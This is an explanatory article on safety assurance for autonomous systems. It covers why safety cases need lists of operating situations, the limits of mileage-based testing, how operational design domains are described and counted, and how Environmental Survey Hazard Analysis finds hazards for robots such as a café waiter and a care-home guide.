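# Situation coverage and environmental hazard analysis for autonomous systems

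## Why does a safety case need a list of situations?

An autonomous system is a machine that senses, decides and acts for long periods without a person controlling or supervising each action. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery robots, survey drones and uncrewed ships. Before such a machine enters service, its developer usually has to persuade someone, such as a regulator, an insurer or the company's own board, that it is safe enough. In many industries the developer does this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The environment makes this argument difficult for a delivery robot on a public street, because its designers can't limit it to a few chosen conditions as they could a factory robot in a cage.

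*Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015), a technical report from the University of York, illustrates the difficulty with two invented incidents. In the first, a heavily loaded courier robot is driving through the suburbs, keeping to the speed limit and giving way to other drivers, when an ice-cream van comes round a corner. The large object on the van's roof looks to the robot something like a missile or a tank gun, so the robot swerves across the opposing lane and through a garden fence, wrecking itself but hurting nobody. In the second, a courier robot is on a fast road in cold weather, watching for ice, when two cars collide ahead. It picks an escape route across the grass that should stop it short of a crowd of children. But the grass is covered in snow and the robot has adjusted its driving only for grass, so its wheels do not grip and it slides towards the children with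 its brakes locked.

Nothing on either robot had broken. A hazard is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, and here the hazard is a heavy robot moving towards people on a surface where it cannot stop. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the designers mean the system to operate, such as road types, weather and other road users. It matters a good deal whether anyone explicitly included or excluded snow in the courier's ODD. A scene is the layout of road, objects and people at one instant. A situation is a configuration of the environment and the system from which events can unfold in many ways, such as cold weather with a collision ahead, snow on the verge and children beyond it. A scenario is a described sequence of events over time, usually written as a test, in which, for example, the car in front brakes at a set moment and the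 courier steers right. One situation can lead to many scenarios, and small differences between them can decide whether the robot hits anyone.

The courier's job is to deliver parcels, and snow and ice-cream vans are not part of that job. *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Harper and Caleb-Solly, 2021) calls such encounters non-mission interactions and gives the example of a robot waiter in a café. Its designers will think about customers, tables and drinks, but perhaps not about a hole in the floor, a child with no interest in ordering, or a guide dog. With older machines this omission seldom mattered, because a human operator handled the unexpected or the owner fenced the machine off. An autonomous system in a public place has neither protection. Alexander and colleagues, following earlier work on robot hazard analysis, suspect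 that most of the hard situations a robot meets are non-mission interactions, though this is their judgement rather than a measured result.

### How far testing by distance can go

The obvious alternative to a list of situations is to drive the vehicle on the road and count the deaths it causes. If it drives far enough without killing anyone, people have some reason to trust it, regardless of which situations it encountered.

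How far is far enough? Suppose the vehicle has the same small probability F of a fatal failure in every mile, and that one mile does not affect the next. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ, which for small F is very nearly e^(−nF). After n clean miles, the question is how large F could be before so clean a record would be a surprise, and by the usual convention a surprise is anything with a probability below 5%. Setting

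e^(−nF) = 0.05

gives nF = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and therefore F ≈ 3/n. So n failure-free miles give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate per mile. (The 95% describes how often the method yields a bound that really does lie above the true rate. It is not the probability that this particular vehicle is safe.)

NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026), from the US road safety agency, estimates 16,750 deaths from January to June 2026. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (2026) gives the rate as 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. With this rate as the human benchmark, setting 3/n equal to 1.02 × 10⁻⁸ gives n ≈ 294 million miles. The half-year rate may be a little low for a whole year. TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) reports 1.10 for all of 2025, which would reduce the distance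 to about 273 million miles. If one fatal failure occurs along the way, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the required distance at the 1.02 rate rises to about 465 million miles.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, made this argument familiar in the car industry. It uses the formula C = 1 − Rⁿ, where C is the confidence, R is the probability of a failure-free mile and n is the number of miles driven. Showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle's fatality rate is no higher than the 2013 human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would take 275 million failure-free miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, (1.96/0.2)². At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the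 same fleet, and longer if the vehicles were safer.

The argument that testing alone cannot demonstrate very high reliability predates driverless cars. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) made it at NASA for systems such as aircraft controls, where the target might be a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that failure rate, testers would expect to wait 1,141,550 years for a single failure with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could repair faults as they appeared and extrapolate the improvement. Using data from six experimental programs and assuming that tests ran a thousand times faster than real operation, they found that it would take 19 to 66 years to find and remove the last bug necessary to meet the target.

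Road vehicles face a much looser target, so distance driven can provide some evidence of their safety. At 25 miles per hour, 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, roughly 2,500 times the rate in the NASA example, and a large enough fleet can drive far enough to come close to demonstrating it. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US areas, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of the expected 58. More common outcomes can be measured over less distance. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over some 50 million miles.

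Waymo's mileage provides evidence only after the vehicles have driven it, however. The company itself calls it "retrospective validation" and uses a safety case to judge whether its vehicles are ready. A new developer has no such mileage, and when an established developer changes its software, the miles it has already driven are partly evidence about a different program. The value of the evidence also depends on where the miles were driven. When a member of a system safety mailing list remarked that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each might be enough to match the human crash rate, Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that the cars must also meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. Waymo's vehicles keep to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) noted, and Phoenix, Los Angeles, San Francisco, Austin and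 Atlanta see little snow, so the vehicles' record is poor evidence about safety on the courier's winter road.

The overall failure rate is a weighted sum, F = Σ wᵢfᵢ, where fᵢ is the failure rate in situation i and wᵢ is the share of miles driven in it. If one mile in a million is snowy, 294 million miles without a fatal failure include only 294 on snow. By the 3/n rule, that record can't rule out a fatal failure rate of one per hundred snowy miles. In a town where one mile in a thousand is snowy, the same vehicle's overall rate could then be a thousand times the human rate.

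A situation too rare to turn up in test mileage may still matter. Alexander and colleagues considered the case for dismissing such situations when tests are generated at random with realistic probabilities, and thought it weak because the probabilities will be at least slightly wrong. Some supposedly rare situations will be common, so a developer with a target of one in a million might want an estimate of one in a hundred million before dismissing a situation. Simulated miles are cheap, but a simulator includes only the conditions, such as snow, that somebody has put there. Harper and Caleb-Solly also point out that when a rare event fails to appear in a simulation, nobody can tell whether it is truly rare or whether an error in the simulator has hidden it.

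### What other tests leave out

If testers cannot just accumulate miles, they have to choose tests. *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (Tahir and Alexander, 2020) describes the possible inputs to a self-driving car as effectively infinite. A coverage criterion is a rule for deciding which inputs to test and when to stop. Software engineers already have several such rules. The York report reviews the main ones and argues that the courier could pass them all and still hit the fence or the children.

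Testers using code coverage keep testing until every function, branch or path in the program has run at least once. Suppose the courier's software distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather. Three tests, one in each kind of weather, exercise all three branches, and the tool reports 100%. It cannot detect that a branch for snow is missing, because it checks only the code that exists. Code coverage can also miss the problem with the ice-cream van. One test with a real threat covers the code for violent evasion, even if harmless objects also trigger it. Stricter forms of code coverage do not help with this. The aviation software standard DO-178C requires one in which tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Alexander and colleagues consider the stated rationale for trusting that measure very thin, and defend its use only as one part of a larger safety effort.

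In requirements coverage, testers check that the system meets each written requirement. This is verification, the comparison of a system with its specification. Leaving snow out of the specification is a failure of validation, the comparison of the specification with the world. If nobody wrote a requirement about snow, nobody writes a test for it. The problem remains even when the requirements look sensible. One example in the York report requires the robot to send a maximum braking command to every wheel motor within 0.1 seconds of detecting a solid object that it would otherwise hit in two seconds. The courier sliding over the snow with its brakes locked could satisfy that rule. It would still break the broader requirement from which an engineer might derive the rule, that the robot must not strike a person at speed, but a tester cannot work out from the broader requirement which situations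 to test. Developers can recognise harm without knowing every way it can happen. In another of the report's examples, a skidding robot hits one pedestrian to avoid three mannequins because it cannot tell people from lifelike statues.

Another approach is to test the robot in scripted scenarios. A team writes a representative set, perhaps a pedestrian stepping out, a car braking ahead and an icy bend, and runs the robot through each. Such sets tend to be small, and each script explores its situation narrowly. The snow incident combined a collision, a decision to leave the road, an unfamiliar surface and a crowd in the wrong place. A library could include each of these in separate scripts but never combine them. Scripts also tend to follow the course of events that their authors expected. Much of the behaviour that matters begins when the robot departs from that course and has to improvise,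 because its own choices then change what it meets next.

The report claims only that the older methods "would not necessarily" have exposed these faults, and an engineer in a cold country would probably think of snow. Its incidents are thought experiments, so they show that such gaps can exist but not how often they do. A more worrying possibility is that testers and programmers overlook the same situations, because they read the same documents and share many assumptions. The tests may then miss exactly the faults that are in the program. Alexander and colleagues hoped that listing situations first and generating tests from the list would make such shared mistakes less likely, because it is a roundabout way to write tests.

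### Learned components

So far the courier's software has consisted of hand-written rules. Most autonomous systems also contain learned components, such as object detectors, whose behaviour comes from training on data. If hand-written rules cover dry, wet and icy roads, a reviewer can read the code and notice that snow is missing. A neural network trained to classify road surfaces has no separate branch for each surface. It puts every image through much the same multiplications and additions, so a single picture can execute nearly every line of the program, which makes code coverage almost meaningless. If the network can only output dry, wet or icy, it will label a picture of snow as one of the three, possibly with high confidence.

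How the network handles snow depends on the examples it learned from. Harper and Caleb-Solly warn that a systematic omission from the training set is likely to reappear as an omission in the system's behaviour. If a team collected its images between April and October, the detector may never have processed a snowy verge. Developers commonly test the trained network on a held-back part of the same collection, which also lacks snow, so the test will not reveal the gap. A high score shows that the network does well on images like those it was trained on. The blind spot shared by testers and programmers is now in the data, and finding it requires comparing the data with an account of the environment that did not come from the data.

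A list of situations is meant to describe the conditions the system may meet. Engineers first write the list, then search it for hazards, including ones unrelated to the system's task. They run tests and measure how much of the list the tests exercise, which is called situation coverage. Since the list, like a specification, can omit a condition such as snow, they also try to estimate the risk from situations that are not on it. They need all of this to argue, in a safety case, that the remaining risk is acceptable for the streets where the courier will drive.

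## How are operating conditions described?

Suppose the courier robot's developer writes that it will operate on "urban roads, in daytime, in light rain". A customer can understand this description, but it is too vague to be much use to a tester. It doesn't define when light rain becomes heavy or whether a gloomy December afternoon counts as daytime, and it leaves out other road users. To count the situations and check which ones the tests have covered, engineers need a list of attributes, a way to measure each one, and a set of levels for grouping the measurements.

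### Standard lists

For road vehicles, the main list of operating conditions is the standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), which divides them into three groups. Scenery is everything with a fixed position, such as lanes, junctions, signs and the road surface. It includes traffic lights and movable bridges because they stay in the same place even though they change state. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, lighting and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. Each group has finer attributes. For example, weather is divided into air temperature, wind, rainfall and snowfall.

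The ISO standard's list of conditions is a useful prompt because a developer who works through it has to decide whether to include snowfall, for example. However, the list describes snowfall by its rate, which doesn't give the depth of snow on a grass verge, and its headings for surfaces concern the area where vehicles are meant to drive. If a robot may leave the road in an emergency, its developer will probably have to extend the list, which ISO permits.

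ISO also distinguishes the ODD, which specifies the conditions the vehicle is designed for, from the target operational domain, which describes the conditions in the place where it will work. If the vehicle will work in a town that gets snow and its ODD excludes snow, the developer can see the gap by comparing the two and plan for it. ISO concedes that no practical ODD will cover everything in the target domain.

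*6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) instead sorts the same surroundings into six layers. The first is the road network with its permanent signs and markings, and the second is roadside structures. The third covers temporary changes to the first two, the fourth dynamic objects, the fifth environmental conditions, and the sixth digital information, including the current state of traffic lights. A tree beside the road is in layer 2, moves to layer 4 while it is falling, and is in layer 3 once it lies across the road.

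The layers let engineers test parts of a system separately. Testing a route planner may require only the road and the traffic, whereas testing a camera system also requires the roadside clutter and the weather. Scholtes and colleagues deliberately leave out goals and expected behaviour so that one description can serve any vehicle. The description therefore omits parts of a situation, such as the courier's heavy load and its plan to escape across the grass, which engineers have to describe separately.

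The final draft of ISO 34504 (ISO, 2023) defines tags, such as "daytime" and "heavy rain", that testers attach to test scenarios. Other tags record what each road user is doing and its role in relation to the vehicle under test. Testers can then search a scenario library by tag and find gaps, such as a lack of night scenarios in heavy rain.

Tags are less convenient for counting because they overlap. A daytime test in heavy rain belongs to "daytime", "heavy rain" and the combination of the two, so adding up the tests in each category would count it three times. Many tags are also loosely defined. ISO gives the example of a bus with six cars around it. One car is clearly in front of the bus and another clearly is not, but whether the other four are in front depends on which part of each vehicle the tester measures from, so two companies could tag the same recording differently.

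*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), from York, covers all kinds of autonomous systems. It replaces the ODD with an operational domain model, which must include everything relevant that the system may interact with, even outside its mission. In its office example, the entry "door" is too coarse because a robot that senses its surroundings by laser may fail to detect a translucent door, so the model must include the door's material. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, the model must list "children" and "adults" instead of "people". Developers must also check that the model has the right scope and level of detail, and keep the results as evidence for the safety case. A standard taxonomy can't supply that evidence, because the right level of detail depends on the system and the place.

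### From a sentence to a single test

A test needs events as well as conditions. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018), by Menzel and colleagues, introduced three levels of detail for describing test scenarios. A functional scenario is written in words, a logical scenario gives a range for each quantity, and a concrete scenario gives each quantity a single value.

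*SceML* (2021), which presents a graphical tool for building scenarios, describes a simple example at three levels of detail. In the functional version, a vehicle turns right at an intersection while a bike crosses the street. In the logical version, the lane is 2.5 to 3.5 metres wide, the vehicle travels at 1.0 to 2.0 metres per second and the bike at 0.8 to 1.2. One concrete version has a 3.0-metre lane, a vehicle travelling at 1.3 metres per second and a bike at 1.0.

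*1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023) points out that the number of concrete scenarios depends on how finely testers step through the ranges. In steps of 0.1, its example has 11 lane widths, 11 vehicle speeds and 5 bike speeds, which make 605 scenarios. Halving the step gives 21 × 21 × 9 = 3,969. Both counts cover only one manoeuvre and don't include weather.

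Engineers also use "concrete" to mean either a set of attribute values or a full description of how everything moves, two senses that *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) separates. The difference matters when the vehicle makes its own decisions, because the lane width and starting speeds do not determine the path it takes. The same values could produce a clean turn with one version of the software and a collision with the next.

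### Counting the combinations

The developer's phrase can now be written as a set of attributes. A draft of ISO 34503 (ISO, 2022) defines light rain as less than 2.5 millimetres per hour. If a vehicle can cope only with light rain, its ODD has to include that limit, because "rain" alone would cover every intensity. The other thresholds in this table are illustrative.

| Attribute | Levels | Number |
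|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | up to 30 km/h; over 30 and up to 50 km/h | 2 |
| Junction | none; with signals; without signals; roundabout | 4 |
| Daylight | 1,000 to under 10,000 lux; 10,000 lux or more | 2 |
| Rainfall | above 0 and under 1 mm/h; 1 to under 2.5 mm/h | 2 |
| Nearest road user within 30 m | none; vehicle; cyclist; pedestrian | 4 |

Multiplying the numbers of levels gives 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 128 combinations. These combinations form a situation space, and each one is a cell. One cell is a roundabout on a 30 km/h road in bright daylight, with rain under 1 mm/h and a cyclist nearby. This cell contains many concrete scenarios, since the cyclist may be at any distance up to 30 metres and heading in any direction.

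If the developer extends the ODD to rain of 7.5 mm/h and adds a third band for it, the count rises to 192. Moving the boundary between the two original rain bands from 1 to 1.5 mm/h leaves the count at 128 but changes what the tests cover. A test at 1.2 mm/h now falls in the lower band, and if it was the only test in its old cell, that cell is now untested.

Adding attributes increases the number of cells much more. A yes-or-no entry for standing water doubles the total from 128 to 256, and ten such entries would bring it to 131,072. Rules that link attributes reduce the total. In an example from the ISO draft, a vehicle may travel at 70 km/h when it is dry but only 40 km/h in rain. If the courier similarly avoids the faster roads in the heavier rain band, one of the four pairings of speed limit and rainfall is removed, leaving 96 of the original 128 cells.

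A threshold also needs a measuring period. The draft lets a manufacturer set a boundary such as two minutes of heavy rain. Two minutes at 30 mm/h deliver 1 mm of water, so if the next 58 minutes are dry, a gauge that averages over an hour will record 1 mm/h, which is light rain by the table. A gauge that reports every minute would record 30 mm/h for the same shower, which is far outside the ODD, though neither gauge measures how much water is left on the road.

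### Choosing the factors and bands

Under ISO 34503, the developer normally writes the operational design domain (ODD). A city council buying a driverless service can also write one, and before deployment the developer should compare its own ODD with the council's needs. The developer and the council each decide how much detail to include. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025), safety standards require well-defined coverage of the operating conditions but leave the boundaries between bands to industry-specific standards or, where none exist, to expert judgement. *ODD Change Management*, from the German software engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE, reports that engineers have no guidance on the right level of detail.

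A developer can use this freedom to merge bands and cover them all with fewer tests. Merging the two levels of speed limit, of daylight and of rainfall would reduce the 128 cells to 16 without making the robot any safer.

The best place for a boundary is where the system's behaviour changes. For rain, this might be the intensity at which a camera can no longer detect lane markings. Nobody knows that intensity before testing, so the first bands are partly guesses and engineers have to revise them. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, recommend starting with very little detail and adding more only when safety analysis shows a need for it. In their example of moisture, designers can't tell whether the model should record rainfall, a wet floor or droplets on the lens until they have chosen the tyres and the camera. Listing every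 property of every object from the start would produce what they call a "state explosion", mostly of data irrelevant to safety. The risk in their approach is that an analyst who starts with "moisture" may never identify the specific form of it that causes an accident.

Narrow bands quickly produce a large number of combinations, as an example from aviation shows. EASA, the European aviation regulator, expects test data to cover the whole ODD of a machine-learning component but has not settled how developers should demonstrate this. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a method and apply it to a system that warns pilots of mid-air collisions. They divide the relative altitude of the two aircraft into 100 bins of 30 feet, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32 bins, and the time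 to closest approach into 60 bins of one second. These four quantities alone make 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 = 6,144,000 combinations. Halving the width of every bin would multiply that by 16, to about 98 million. Wider bins would leave fewer combinations to cover but could hide a dangerous region, so Stefani and colleagues suggest setting the width of each parameter's bins by how critical the parameter is.

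At the other extreme, *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) borrows the tag structure of ISO 34504 to describe a warehouse with four yes-or-no questions: whether the vehicle is passing through a door, whether a fixed obstacle is in its path, whether a person is present, and whether another vehicle is present. This gives 2⁴ = 16 situations, few enough to test them all. But "person present" applies equally to a worker at the far end of an aisle and one stepping out from behind a shelf. Splitting it into "near" and "far" would raise the count to 24. Proma and colleagues also drop from their final grid any situation that did not occur in testing, and acknowledge that this may remove rare but dangerous ones.

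### Descriptions a computer can check

Comparing a written ODD with thousands of test files by hand is slow and prone to error. In April 2025 ASAM (2025), a standards association for the car industry, released OpenODD 1.0.0, a common format for writing ODDs as structured text files or spreadsheets, with rules that include or exclude conditions. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes OpenODD's restrictive mode, which excludes any condition the writer does not mention, and its permissive mode, which includes it. For the courier, a permissive ODD that omits snow implies that the robot can operate in it. A restrictive ODD that omits snow rules it out, but this protects people only if the robot can recognise snow and respond safely.

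Software can also catch mistakes in the file. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) wrote the ISO 34503 list in a configuration language from Apple. Their template accepts only lane widths between 2.7 and 3.2 metres, and it will not produce a finished ODD until the writer chooses left-hand or right-hand traffic. The tool in *VeriODD* (2025) translates an ODD into logical formulas. A program called a solver can then check whether the ODD's rules are consistent and whether current conditions satisfy them. This check could reveal that one rule requires at least 60 km/h on main roads while another allows no more than 40 km/h in rain, which leaves no permitted speed on a main road in rain.

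*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that complex ODDs need something more general than a tree of headings, and turns to ontologies, which are formal vocabularies of things, their properties and the relations between them. A tree can list vans and large plastic ice creams, but an ontology can also record that the ice cream is on the roof of the van, or that the van is blocking the view of a child. Somebody still has to think of each relation before the ontology can include it, and although a solver can find a contradiction between two rules about rain, it can't find an attribute that nobody has defined.

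### What a fixed list leaves out

In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) list the factors that mattered in autonomous vehicle projects they had worked on. The list has 50 entries, many of which contain a dozen items. The operating conditions include social norms, out-of-date maps and places where stop signs are blue. The objects include funeral processions, street dining and a bouncing drink can that a sensor might mistake for an obstacle, and the faults include smashed insects on the sensors. They consider it generally reasonable to expect a human driver to handle these.

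Koopman and Fratrik arrange the entries on four axes: operating conditions, objects and events, manoeuvres, and fault management. They think a developer has to address every combination across the axes, either by making the vehicle handle it or by declaring it outside the intended use. Taking one entry from each axis gives 8 × 17 × 4 × 21 = 11,424 combinations, before anyone divides an entry into levels. This number is only a rough indication of size because, as they admit, the axes overlap. They also warn against dismissing combinations as unlikely, because in a large fleet some vehicle will often meet an unlikely one.

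Koopman and Fratrik call their own list "almost certainly incomplete". Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, observe that such descriptions rest on human understanding of how conditions vary, and that developers use them to shape data collection, testing and deployment. An omission can therefore affect all three. A developer can add snow on the ground, for example, only after somebody has noticed it is missing. Developers can look for such gaps using hazard analysis, including Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis (ESHA), which works through broad categories of environmental feature.

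## How are hazards in the environment found?

Between April and June 2011, a team at Bristol Robotics Laboratory met six times to look for hazards in a design for a robot waiter. The robot would wait in a café until a customer called it, take an order, fetch the drink from the bar and deliver it. The team hoped to add to the list of common hazards in a new safety standard for personal care robots. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) explains why the team proposed a new method instead.

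The team began with SHARD, a method the University of York had developed for software. They divided the waiter's job into tasks and applied six guide words to each. "Omission" means that a function does not happen when it should, and "commission" that it happens when it shouldn't. "Early" and "late" cover timing errors, "coarse" covers obviously wrong values, and "subtle" covers wrong but plausible ones. For the task of picking up a drink, the team found that the arm might drive into the table, a weak grip might let the cup slip, and the cup might spin in the gripper and spill. Their remedies included proximity sensors on the arm and a four-fingered gripper.

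The guide words worked well for errors inside the robot but gave the team little help with what was outside it. For example, a motor fault that sends the robot waiter across the room too fast could damage a chair or seriously injure a child. The team could not judge how bad the fault was without knowing what might be in the room, and none of the guide words prompted them to find out. They identified only the outside things already in the job description. The team found the same gap in other researchers' published analyses of a walking aid and of a therapy robot for disabled children. They also worried that a manufacturer might assume a complete set of guide words would identify every hazard.

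Dogramadzi and colleagues separate mission tasks, which make up a robot's job, from non-mission tasks, which it performs to stay in working order or to avoid causing harm, such as moving aside for an ambulance. They suggest that non-mission tasks may make up the great majority of what an autonomous robot has to do, based on how many such encounters came up in their sessions, but they give no count.

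They also use the distinction to define degrees of autonomy. A robot is more autonomous the more non-mission encounters it has to handle by itself. A driverless train on a closed track has almost none, so it is only automatic. On this view autonomy is expensive, because finding non-mission encounters and designing for them becomes the largest part of development. Keeping a human supervisor may be cheaper for some robots.

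### Sorting the surroundings

The Bristol team developed ESHA to find these encounters. Analysts use it early in the design, before they look for internal failures with a method such as SHARD. They can't list every object a robot may meet, so they work through a fixed set of categories and write down the examples they expect where the robot will work. This table shows the categories, with examples for a café.

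| Group | Category | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental features | Terrain areas | seating area, corridor |
| | Terrain surfaces | carpet, polished tiles |
| | Terrain features | wall, full-height mirror |
| | Ambient conditions | low sun, humidity |
| | Other | anything the first four miss |
| Obstacles and simple objects | Point | small lamp |
| | Linear | cable, doorstep |
| | Surface | spilt drink, papers on the floor |
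| | Volumetric, fixed | built-in counter |
| | Volumetric, movable | chair, suitcase |
| | Volumetric, moving | rolling ball |
| Agents | Automatic systems | automatic door |
| | Autonomous systems and other robots | cleaning robot |
| | Animals | guide dog |
| | Humans | customer, running child |

The team arrived at these categories by first dividing everything around the robot into background and separate objects. They then divided the objects into agents, which move with a purpose, and simple objects. They divided the simple objects by shape, as a robot's sensors might perceive them, into points, lines, surfaces and volumes. They reasoned that anything with a shape has to fall under one of these four headings, whereas a list of named things would never end. The four named kinds of environmental feature do not cover every possibility, so the team added "other" to remind analysts to look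 for exceptions.

Dogramadzi and colleagues therefore argue that the classification's categories are complete, although nobody can list every instance. A guide dog belongs under "animals" even if nobody has thought of guide dogs, but the designers will provide for one only if somebody lists it, and the categories can't guarantee that.

Completeness of this kind is also easy to achieve. "Dogs" and "everything that is not a dog" together cover the whole world, but would be useless to an analyst. Useful categories help people think of things they would otherwise miss. Dogramadzi and colleagues admit that their choice of categories is arbitrary, though guided by their knowledge of the problem, and they proposed to judge it by whether analysts found it helpful.

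They also tried to make the categories mutually exclusive, but one thing can still fit several. In an early trial, a group studying a rescue robot listed stairs as an area, a surface and a linear obstacle. The overlap does no harm while people are looking for hazards, and it may even help, because stairs that a robot has to climb present different problems from stairs that it might fall down. It would cause trouble for anyone counting the entries, as overlapping tags do in a scenario library.

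### From an object to a safety requirement

Analysts then fill in a worksheet row for each potentially harmful interaction. They enter a reference number and the object's name, then describe the normal interaction, meaning what the robot should do when it meets the object. Next, they choose a keyword for the way this could go wrong and describe the failure. Finally, they record the consequences and the measures that could prevent or limit the harm. Two rows for the café robot might look like this:

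| No. | Object | Interaction | Failure type | Failure details | Consequence | Safety measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doorstep | Stay clear of the edge | Failure to interact | Sensors point over the step, and a wheel drops off it | Robot falls on a customer; damaged sensors cause a later accident | Sensor that points at the floor; no small steps where the robot works |
| 2 | Guide dog lying by a table | Pass at a distance | Too much interaction | Robot classifies the dog as a bag and pushes it aside | Injured dog; owner pulled off balance | Minimum distance from low objects near occupied tables; limit on pushing force |

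The first row adapts an entry from a 2011 workshop, and the second is invented. The original design study had assumed a flat, single-storey floor with no stairs, and such an assumption can lead designers to overlook details like the doorstep. The workshop participants also realised that a fall could damage the robot's sensors and lead to a second accident.

Dogramadzi and colleagues group the safety measures as existing robot standards do. Inherent measures, such as soft materials or a weak motor, work without action by the robot. Safeguards, such as an emergency stop that the robot triggers itself, work only if the robot detects the danger. Where neither is possible, the manufacturer has to rely on instructions to users. Harper and Caleb-Solly add that each hazard can be turned into one or more tests. For the second row, testers might place a model dog beside a table, with its tail in the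 robot's path, and check whether the robot keeps its distance.

### The first trials

People outside the Bristol team first tried the method in September 2011, at a workshop for researchers in a European project on human–robot interaction. A group of four spent less than two hours analysing the robot waiter and produced numerous safety requirements. The organisers thought a longer session would have yielded many more. However, the group needed help from the method's developers to finish, and left out the column for failure details because they found it hard to fill in. The guidelines did not make clear that analysts should complete one row before starting the next, so one session became "a little chaotic" and it was easier to overlook something.

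Another group at the workshop analysed a robot that would search collapsed buildings. One of their entries was the edge of a vertical drop. To stop the robot from driving over it, they proposed scanning the ground with several kinds of sensor, fitting hooks at the back to catch the surface, anchoring the robot with an explosive bolt, and building it long with its mass in the middle. Participants reported that the method had made them consider issues they might otherwise have missed. But none of the researchers or supervisors knew enough about rescue work to be confident that they had identified the right hazards.

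The most extensive trial was a master's project in 2012 on a robot that guides elderly people around a care home while they rest a hand on it. The student's list included spilt marbles, full-height mirrors, exotic pets and children who play with the robot. For the staircase, the student considered that the robot might fail to notice the stairs or mistake them for a wall. The robot might fall on someone, or its wheels might spin on the spot until they were hot enough to burn. The proposed measures included a baby gate and a warning that the robot cannot climb stairs.

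The student brainstormed this list without surveying a real care home, and completed worksheets for only some of the items. Dogramadzi and colleagues acknowledge that an expert might challenge some assumptions and that the list would not be good enough for a commercial product. They also found that analysts can't ignore the robot's mission altogether, because they need to know roughly what it will be doing before they can say what it might meet.

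The trials show that newcomers can use ESHA with some help, but they are weak evidence that it finds more hazards than other methods. The closest comparison is the robot waiter, which the developers analysed with SHARD and the workshop group analysed with ESHA, but the two groups had different experience and worked for different lengths of time. Dogramadzi and colleagues planned to test their claim of completeness with a full analysis of a single robot, but none of these trials attempted one.

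### A firmer basis for the categories

Seven years later, Harper and Caleb-Solly conceded that there was no objective proof that the original categories were complete. The Bristol team had based them mainly on vision, so they include points and lines but fit the other senses less well. The student in the care home, for example, had to list a vacuum cleaner as a point obstacle because it makes noise.

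Harper and Caleb-Solly looked for a formal ontology whose most general categories would cover everything without overlapping. It also had to describe parts and wholes, events, causes and boundaries. Some boundaries exist only by convention, such as the centre line of a road. A robot can cross the line without touching anything, but other drivers behave differently on either side of it, so an analyst who considers only shapes could easily leave it out.

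None of the ontologies they reviewed met all their requirements. They chose the Unified Foundational Ontology, which divides individual things into those that persist through time, such as a table, and those that unfold over time, such as a spill. They thought this division was incomplete and proposed adding two types from a 1970 philosophical scheme. They had not yet established whether all the pieces could be combined consistently.

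They expected the ontology to be complete at the most abstract level, but not once they used it to describe a real place. Even if engineers can list every component of a road, such as straight sections, bends and junctions, they can combine these in so many ways that they may never finish a catalogue of possible roads. The ontology would at least show where the gaps are, turning "unknown unknowns" into "known unknowns". For example, a developer would know that its list of junction layouts was unfinished, but not which layout was missing.

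A formal proof would strengthen the argument that a developer has searched systematically more than it would improve the search itself. Snow on a grass verge fits easily into the original categories, but an analyst can still forget it, and better categories would not make that less likely. Harper and Caleb-Solly were mainly interested in the argument, because they wanted to show that a developer had done everything reasonably practicable. They report generally positive comments from later workshops, but most of the participants were robotics researchers and students with no background in safety engineering. The comments also included a concern that the number of combinations might make the method unworkable for complex systems.

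### An uncrewed ship

Bolbot, Theotokatos and Wennersberg (2022) adapted ESHA for autonomous ships in *A method to identify and rank objects and hazardous interactions*. Their example is an imagined crewless version of a 75-metre cargo ship that delivers feed to fish farms on the Norwegian coast. An autonomous navigation system makes the first decisions, and people in a remote control centre can step in.

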